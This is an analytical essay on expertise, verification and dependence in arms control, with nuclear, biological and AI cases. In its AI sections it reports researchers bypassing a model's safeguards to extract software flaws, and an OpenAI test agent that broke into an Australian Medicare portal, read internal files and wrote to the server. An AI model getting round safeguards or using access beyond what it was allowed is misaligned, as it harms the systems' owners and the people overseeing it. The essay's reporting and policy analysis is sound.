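The two countries also built a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the closed container, and a computer checks whether the measurement matches what the owner has declared. The operators see only a green or a red light, and the detailed measurement never leaves the device. The owner must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged it to show green. The two countries dealt with this by designing the device jointly, so that both understood every part.

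Norwegian scientists could do half of this work because it required knowledge of radiation, electronics and procedures, not bomb design. But the British half drew on Britain's weapons laboratory, whose staff knew which details an inspector must not see. The exercises also did not use real warheads, so they could not show whether a nuclear power would trust such a device with its actual designs.

### When experts get in the way

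Some people think too much expertise can wreck a negotiation, and they often cite the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The United States, Britain and Japan met that summer to extend an earlier treaty on battleships to smaller warships. The talks broke down over cruisers after six weeks. The British wanted about 70, many of them small, to protect their trade routes. The Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted fewer but larger ships with bigger guns. Naval officers had a large role in the delegations, and each side's officers defended the fleet their navy wanted.

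All three countries built cruisers, so a lack of contributory expertise could not explain their failure to agree. Three years later they reached an agreement in London, after the British prime minister and the American president had settled the main points. Britain reduced its demand to 50 cruisers. Politicians led the talks and naval officers advised them, although some American admirals opposed the result.

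Other factors complicate the comparison. In 1927 the British cabinet had also resisted equality with the United States, and the governments had prepared badly. By 1930 relations between them had improved. The admirals' demands also reflected real differences in what each country had to defend. Still, it seems fair to conclude that people who have spent their careers building a weapon should not decide alone how many their country needs.

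In 1958, American planners made the mistake of leaving political judgments to technical experts. A panel led by Hans Bethe assessed the political advantages of a test ban, though it included no diplomats or political scientists. At the Geneva conference, the State Department had only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The Office of Technology Assessment later described verification as political as well as technical. Seismologists can estimate how likely a network is to miss a small test, but deciding how much that would matter takes political judgment.

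### How arms control ideas crossed borders

Experts have also made agreements possible. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article that arms control began as the idea of an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and its solution. In the late 1950s physicists, economists and strategists at universities and at RAND worked out that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely without disarming. They argued, for example, that missile defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's.

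According to Adler, the idea spread through members of the group who joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and through others who explained their thinking to Soviet scientists at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. In 1967 American leaders urged the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but he rejected the idea that defence could be harmful. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

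Other causes could explain that treaty. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the Soviets had reason to stop an American programme they might not match. Adler's account is more persuasive on how Soviet officials came to discuss the problem in the same terms as the Americans than on why the treaty was agreed. Richards and Zavales describe a smaller example from 1962, when three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed automatic seismic stations. Within months both governments were negotiating over where to put them.

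Some members of these networks had designed bombs, which helped them win trust, but some of the most influential had not. Thomas Schelling, who did as much as anyone to develop the theory of arms control, was an economist. Contact between experts does not guarantee agreement. The seismologists who met for weeks in 1959 had the same data but still disagreed along national lines.

### Who could verify an agreement on AI

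Governments could agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, or to require safety tests before training continues. Proposals for verifying such an agreement usually combine several checks, because none is enough alone, and the checks involve quite different skills.

| What verifiers would check | Skills they would need | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| That nobody has hidden a large data centre | Reading satellite images, electricity records and chip sales | Intelligence agencies, energy companies, some research groups |
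| That the chips are where their owner says they are | Hardware security and chip design | Chip companies and security laboratories |
| That a computation was what its owner declared | Experience with large training runs | Frontier companies, a few institutes and universities |
| That a model is as safe as its developer says | Designing tests of dangerous abilities | Developers, the British and American institutes, METR |
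| That inspectors learn no trade secrets | Cryptography and information barriers | Cryptographers, weapons laboratories, Norwegian institutes |

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described in 2023 how the third check might work. While a model trains, each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of part of the model. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick some chips, compare their fingerprints with the developer's record and rerun parts of the training to see whether they get the same result. They would need powerful chips of their own or access to the developer's. They would also need engineers who can tell cheating from the slight differences that can arise between honest runs.

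Underground nuclear tests send out seismic waves that other countries can detect, but an AI model gives off no comparable signal of what it can do. Satellites and power records can reveal a large data centre's heat and electricity use, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A violator could also spread training over many small sites, much as a muffled nuclear test can be hidden among small earthquakes. Verifiers would therefore depend more on access inside the country than seismologists did, and governments would have to accept the kind of inspections that the Soviet Union refused for decades.

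Verifiers would also have a worse version of the Nevada problem, because the link between computation and ability shifts with every better training method, while a test site's link between yield and magnitude depends on the rock and stays much the same. To keep the conversion up to date, verifiers would need regular results from current models of known ability, which would serve the same purpose as the explosions whose yields the Soviets shared.

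A country with no frontier company could still contribute much of this. Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish institutes could work on finding data centres, securing chips and designing information barriers, as they did on seismology and chemistry, and they could start before any treaty exists. The Netherlands and Taiwan know far more than most nuclear powers about how companies make advanced chips.

Recent experience of training the largest models is the hardest expertise to find outside the leading companies. People with that experience are the most likely to think of the AI equivalent of muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity. Most of them work for a few companies in the United States and China, the two countries that an agreement would most need to bind, so a neutral inspectorate would have to hire them away or trust what they told it.

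## What happens to states that depend on foreign or corporate expertise

Few governments will ever employ people who have trained the largest AI models. The rest have to rely on what those people's employers will share and what the employers' governments will let them share. Britain has been the United States' closest partner in two dangerous fields, the atomic bomb in the 1940s and AI today, and it has lost access both times.

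### Britain and the American bomb

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tonnes. A British committee's report the next year helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. The British were lukewarm when President Roosevelt suggested running the work jointly. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, and in January 1943 they stopped sharing most of what they knew. Winston Churchill restored the exchange that August through an agreement signed in Quebec, and British scientists went to Los Alamos.

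In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full atomic cooperation would continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. They kept the agreement secret, and Roosevelt died seven months later. The senators who drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not know about it. Their Act banned giving other countries secret information about atomic weapons, with no exception for Britain, which had helped to make them. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have passed it if he had known about the agreement.

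The Americans could withhold new results, but British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The exclusion made the work slower and more expensive, but the scientists' knowledge was still current.

Britain also tried to bargain for renewed access to American nuclear information. It had a claim on half the uranium ore that it and the United States were buying from the Belgian Congo, and the Quebec agreement gave it a veto over American use of the bomb. In January 1948 it gave up the veto, and its share of the ore for two years, in return for information on nine subjects, which did not include weapon design. Talks on a fuller exchange collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, who had been working in Britain since the war, confessed to spying.

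The law changed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which alarmed Americans about Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, flew to Washington that month, and President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Act. The amended version allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The congressional committee responsible explained that theoretical knowledge and a few tests were not enough, and that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed their agreement on 3 July 1958.

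Britain's expertise was therefore a legal condition of the agreement, which is good evidence for the frontier view, but expertise alone was not enough. Britain had been testing atomic bombs for five years before Eisenhower made his promise, and he made it two weeks before Britain's first fully successful test of a hydrogen bomb. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement. Canada, which had worked on the wartime project and supplied uranium but built no weapons, got no designs either. The United States seems to have shared its designs only with a trusted ally that had its own expertise, and Sputnik gave it a reason to want help.

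Britain became more dependent on the United States once cooperation resumed. It adopted an American warhead design. In 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile and ordered an American one, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled two years later. Macmillan had to persuade President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. From 1962 Britain tested its bombs in Nevada, so when the United States stopped testing in 1992, Britain had nowhere to test.

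Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key describes the nuclear programme as deeply reliant on American technical support and political backing. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent cross-party group, estimated that the force would probably last months rather than years if the Americans withdrew all their help.

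Britain has kept its own weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, partly because its 1958 agreement with the United States is an exchange, and a partner with nothing to offer would soon get little from it. In the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, Britain sent the United States more than five tonnes of plutonium in return for enriched uranium and tritium. The laboratory also lets Britain judge what it is buying, though a government that can judge a missile may still be unable to build a replacement.

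### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a limited group early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Members were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had comparable tools. At first the American and British governments were the only ones with access, alongside about 50 American companies, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in fifteen partner countries, including the Australian government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join.

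On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both versions, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

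The American government had itself depended on a company for the information behind this decision. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told senior officials about the bypass.

The US government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to users everywhere the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its foreign partners.

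Britain's AI Security Institute lost little knowledge in those 18 days. At METR's current estimate of the pace of progress, AI time horizons grow by about 12 per cent over that period. A minister also told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had used the institute's findings to advise companies, mostly to take basic precautions that also work against the new models. One peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including flaws that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this.

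When Washington called the models a security risk and Anthropic called the flaw narrow, Britain could judge the dispute using its own test results. A government without its own testing institute had to decide whether to believe Washington or Anthropic, and it could not test the models while they were unavailable.

During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and said it stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The American government's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Foreign institutes, even the British one, could not check these findings themselves until the order ended.

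ENISA lost more time. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the bodies the order cut off, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. It therefore seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Accounts of the harm to ordinary users differ. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built into their work. Key thinks the disruption was minimal because Fable had been available for only a few days. Key's account seems more likely, but the same order a year after release could have done far more damage.

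Downing Street spent the weekend after the 2026 order asking the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". Britain's expertise had won it early access from Anthropic but did not influence the Commerce Department. The order made no exception for an ally that knew enough, as American law had in 1958.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that Anthropic's models raised serious security concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission argued that Europe needed more technology of its own and that existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity could help it manage the risks. It also opened talks with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore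 European access without Washington's agreement.

Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all called for European control over AI despite their political differences, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single supplier for critical services.

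A company can also withhold a model without being ordered to. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first, although comparable American organisations had access. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before, so British evaluators still had recent experience of a leading model.

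Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called Anthropic's decision "just the start" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relies on Britain's testing institute for more than another two years. He argued that Washington may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That is a guess about motives, and Anthropic may have had a more ordinary reason. But because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, a British institute with no new access for a year would struggle much more than British bomb designers did in 1946.

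### A breach that Australia learned about three months later

States depend on private companies for information about each other as well as about AI. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone this year at the White House's request. A small country that uses commercial images to monitor its neighbours could lose access in the same way.

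Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it that one of the company's agents had broken into a government computer. On 19 June the agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

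Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

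| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring by OpenAI, or detection by the Australian agency |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | A legal duty to report |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | A direct contact and clear rules for passing on warnings |

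Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that a new rule for AI companies may do the same. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, which would have cut the 92-day delay by more than a quarter. Most of the remaining delay came before the company noticed the breach.

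A reporting duty works only if companies look for incidents. OpenAI found this one because it chose to search its old records, and a law that punished late reports without requiring such searches might discourage companies from searching. Australia's government also wants a regulator that can fine companies for security failures and for refusing independent checks, and it intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

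More expertise would have helped in some places but not others. The server carried out instructions that anyone could send through its public interface without a password, a flaw that ordinary security testing can find. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Staff at Services Australia understood the flaw well enough to confirm it within four days of reading the warning, including a weekend. The warning had gone to an inbox that also received hoaxes, and the government's AI specialists worked elsewhere.

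Access to a frontier model did not prevent the breach either. Australia's government had gained access to Mythos about two weeks before the breach, and the American order came between the two events. Nobody could have checked every government website in that time, so the breach does not show that such access is useless.

### How good the alternatives are

How much a country loses when a supplier cuts it off depends on what it can use instead. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, call the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They argue that a middle power, a country with some influence but no leading AI company, should base its strategy on the size of this gap and the speed of AI progress.

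If AI progress is fast and the gap between the best systems and cheaper ones is large, the predicted outcome is a "Chokepoint World", in which the United States has both the means and the motive to keep the best systems for itself and a few favoured allies. If the gap is small, a country that loses access can switch to a cheaper model, and the United States gains little by cutting it off.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the two variables are connected. If open models stay four months behind the best models, the best models' time horizons are about 1.5 times as long as those of open models at METR's older rate of progress, and about 2.2 times as long at the current rate.

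In June, Anthropic's newer models had only a small lead in the abilities that had prompted the order. Anthropic tested its older models and competitors' models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, which remained freely available. Several found the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report, and all of them could show how to exploit the one flaw that Fable had exploited. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the British institute's tests also suggest that a competitor was not far behind. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, an early version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one of ten.

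Ten attempts per model are too few to show how much better Mythos was. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos would get at least three of the four by chance about 29 per cent of the time. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order did little for American security because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. That seems right for the flaw in Fable, but it is less clear for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model.

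The premium was far larger in 1946, when no one sold a cheaper atomic bomb and Britain had to make its own.

When the best AI model is only slightly better than the next, a ministry can run its software on the second-best one. That helps less with governing AI, because a government's evaluators cannot learn what Mythos will do by testing Kimi. If they wait until an open model has the same dangerous ability, attackers will have it too. Early access gives a government time to prepare, which matters more the faster AI improves. Britain used that time to warn its companies before the June release.

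### What a dependent state can do

Many governments responded to the June order by promising their own models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group of British companies, including the defence firm BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Lord Tarassenko, who declared that he advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the House of Lords that it could lead a team to train a model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

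Like Europe's own models, a model at that price could be a useful fallback but would bring little influence. The Americans rewarded Britain in 1958 for a nuclear programme that could already make a variety of weapons, and a cheap model well behind the leaders would be a poor equivalent.

A country that builds its own AI still depends on foreign hardware. Gupta points out that India's national programme has installed more than 38,000 AI chips, all foreign, and that about 90 per cent of the country's AI computing runs on American servers. However, a foreign supplier can cut off access to a model more easily than it can take back chips it has delivered.

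The British government prefers to make something that other countries need. In the same debate the minister described a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip, as a way to gain leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that controlling part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But they also cite Taiwan, which benefits today from investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, so a country that starts now may wait a long time for its influence.

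Leverage is also hard to use for small purposes. A government could plausibly threaten to withhold a vital component if it lost all access to advanced AI, but the same threat would hardly be plausible if its testing institute had missed the chance to test one model. Britain's experience with the Congo's uranium in 1948 suggests that a country can give up a valuable asset and get little of what it wants in return.

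A negotiated promise of access would be cheaper. A University of Surrey paper on the June events recommends access guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. A contract with an American company could not have stopped the Commerce Department's order. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend service, but a lawsuit takes much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had.

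Agreements between governments can fail too. Churchill's 1944 agreement did not survive in Congress, which knew nothing about it. The 1958 agreement went through Congress under a public law and has lasted 68 years. A similar agreement on AI would be more likely to survive if it covered only a few people. Washington might find it easier to exempt a hundred British evaluators from a future ban than every British user, especially if the evaluators shared their findings. In June, however, the United States refused Britain outright, and a wider technology agreement between the two countries was on hold.

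Smaller countries could also pool their testing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) urges middle powers to cooperate more closely, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve some independence, although none alone can match the United States or China. A joint institute could afford more staff and computing power than most of its members could, and a company would find it harder to refuse a large group of customers than one small country. But an order like June's would still bar all the institute's foreign staff at once.

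The European Union has tried to rely on law instead of goodwill. Its AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to demand information about a general-purpose model and access to it for evaluation. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. These powers might have helped in a case like Mythos 5.1, where the company appears to have made the choice. They would be much weaker in a case like June's, when Anthropic could not have obeyed both the EU and the US government.

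Britain has no statutory power to require AI testing before deployment. Its AI minister told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A country that does legislate needs leverage over companies based abroad. Australia has some because data centres proposed there in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic were still awaiting government approval in September. It will also need people to do the testing, which it plans to assign to its AI Safety Institute. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the plan by asking, "Where are those people?"

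## Whether keeping experts current makes the danger worse

Australia wants more AI specialists so that it can protect itself, and most governments would say the same of their own experts. But people who study a dangerous technology have to handle it, or at least work out how someone could misuse it, and to foreign governments that can look like preparation for an attack. The experts may also make discoveries that a spy or a disgruntled colleague could steal, and some bring the outlook of the industry they came from.

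### The hydrogen bomb and the cost of waiting

In the autumn of 1949 American officials had to decide whether to find out if a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years. The Army had guessed 1960 and the Navy 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Edward Teller and a few allies in Congress and the government wanted to respond with the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

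Herbert York, who in 1952 became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reconstructed the secret debate after the government declassified the main document. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) explains that supporters thought Soviet scientists were bound to succeed eventually, and that if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power. They wanted Americans to learn before the Soviets did whether the weapon could work.

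The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of leading scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. The committee met on 29 and 30 October. It judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members who attended opposed it. Six of them wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. They argued that its power had no upper limit, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

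The committee did want to keep learning about fusion, and it strongly supported research on "boosting", which uses a small fusion reaction to make an atomic bomb more efficient. But it believed that only exploding a superbomb would show that a design worked, so the United States could not find out for certain whether the threat was real without creating it.

President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950 and ordered an all-out programme that March. Within months new calculations showed that Teller's design would not work. Hans Bethe thought scientists could have done these calculations before Truman decided, because the data already existed (quoted in Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990). In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, and on 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a 10-megaton device called Mike.

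Some of the government's advisers had tried to postpone that test. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had appointed a panel on disarmament in the spring of 1952, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Vannevar Bush among its members. It considered asking Moscow for a mutual halt to hydrogen bomb tests before either side had held one. Such an agreement would have needed no inspectors, because each country could detect the other's explosions from outside. Opponents could reply that Soviet scientists would continue their research until they were ready to test, while the Americans gave up a lead they were about to prove. The administration held the test three days before the election of Truman's successor.

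York later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and exploded its first partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as it did. The United States would have detected the test, recognised that it involved fusion and started a crash programme of its own.

| First test of a true superbomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
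|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In York's worst case, the Americans would have been somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. He thought this gap hardly mattered, since a country usually needs several years to turn a prototype into many weapons, and American industry could produce them faster. The United States would also have had an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton, about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

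York expected the Soviets to be slower in the more probable case because they would not have learned from the Mike test. The Soviets did learn from the explosion that a much bigger bomb was possible, and they may have learned more from its fallout. Bethe said that competent scientists could have worked out the key idea from the debris. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Britain did this with debris from the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had given it. Bush had warned that Mike would help the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout, so nobody knows how much the fallout helped them.

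One reply to York is that restraint would have achieved nothing. An essay in The New York Review of Books dates the Soviet decision to the same months as Truman's, or possibly earlier. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. This is strong evidence that the Soviets would not have followed an American example, but York had already assumed they would not.

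York's dates are easier to challenge. Bethe attributed the successful design to "a series of accidents", including preparations for a 1951 fusion experiment that was a response to the Soviet bomb. Without the crash programme, Teller and Ulam might not have had their idea, and a team that started in 1953 might have needed much longer than York allowed even in his worst plausible case. Still, the United States had about 3,000 atomic bombs in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200, so a delay of several years would probably not have tempted Moscow to attack.

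York argues for keeping experts but against racing to build. Waiting would have carried little risk because the United States had scientists who could recognise fusion in a foreign test and start a programme quickly. It would also have been safe because the Soviets could not test in secret and the Americans had another weapon to deter an attack in the meantime, two advantages that few other technologies offer.

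### Secret work on germ weapons

Other countries cannot detect a biological experiment from abroad the way seismologists detect a nuclear test. On 4 September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live germs to see how well it would work. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had made only harmless microbes in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

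Officials defended the projects as necessary for understanding threats, and they had good reason to worry after failing for so long to grasp the scale of the Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows countries to hold germs for protective purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify.

Critics said the work violated the treaty or came close to doing so. The convention's separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment makes no exception for defence. It covers equipment designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and government lawyers disagreed about whether this included a copy made for testing. The vaccine project was easier to defend because the strain already existed in Russia, and a test on a different strain might not have shown whether the vaccine protected soldiers.

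Keeping the projects secret did as much harm as carrying them out. The United States had left them out of the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange, and in July 2001 it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Foreign governments then learned about the projects from a newspaper.

An analyst in another country had to judge the Americans' intentions from their actions. The odds formula from Dimona shows how secret tests would affect that judgement, using invented numbers. If the analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States has a hidden offensive programme, the odds are 1 to 9. An offensive programme would certainly test bomblets in secret, while a purely defensive one might do so one time in five. Learning of secret tests therefore multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, which is a probability of about 36 per cent. If the Americans had declared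 the tests and invited observers, the estimate would probably have fallen, because a country hiding an offensive programme would rarely do that.

Defensive work can also go wrong at home. A few weeks after the disclosures, someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert the government employed to prevent such attacks. The government responded by funding much more biodefence research, and in 2009 congressional auditors reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

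### The dispute over codes in December 2026

There is a stronger case that research into breaking codes makes people safer, because users can replace a weak code once they know about it, though attackers can use the same discovery until users switch. In 2026 AI companies began finding weaknesses faster than expected, and governments had to decide whether the companies should continue.

Two sets of discoveries caused some confusion. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest codes. These "post-quantum" codes are supposed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. The papers describe no practical attack. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI had privately told the government about weaknesses in older codes that still protect much of the internet.

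On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged everyone to switch to post-quantum codes immediately. The next day The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to give any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

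OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a joint statement that did not mention the request. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause and, quoting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Agence France-Presse, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), took this as a sign that the tests were continuing.

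VandeHei (2026) added on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. The companies have not broken the codes, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to decide whether a change of code is urgent. Let $x$ be the number of years that information must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to switch to a safe code, and $z$ the number of years until an attacker can break the old one. There is a problem if

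$$x + y > z$$

How long a message must stay secret matters because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The American and British target for the switch is the start of 2031, so $y$ is about 4. For a secret that must last ten years, the old encryption must therefore stay unbroken for 14 years. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, which cuts that to about ten and a half years.

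The research therefore helps defenders by persuading people to reduce $y$. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of the new information. But the research also reduces $z$ if a spy steals it. A pause would keep $z$ larger only if attackers depended on the American companies' work and could not soon do the same work themselves.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, thinks they could. She welcomes coordination with security agencies on what to disclose, but says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She argues that people come to trust codes that survive open attempts to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument is standard among cryptographers.

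Her point about open testing applies better to the new codes than to the old ones, because everyone is about to rely on the new codes and finding a flaw now could save the world from switching twice. Anthropic's own papers lowered its long-term confidence in one family of them. Once the companies knew enough about the old codes to raise the alarm, developing the attack further gave defenders less new information and gave a thief more to steal. The NSA's reported request makes most sense for that work. If foreign laboratories are only months behind, however, even a successful pause would gain only months.

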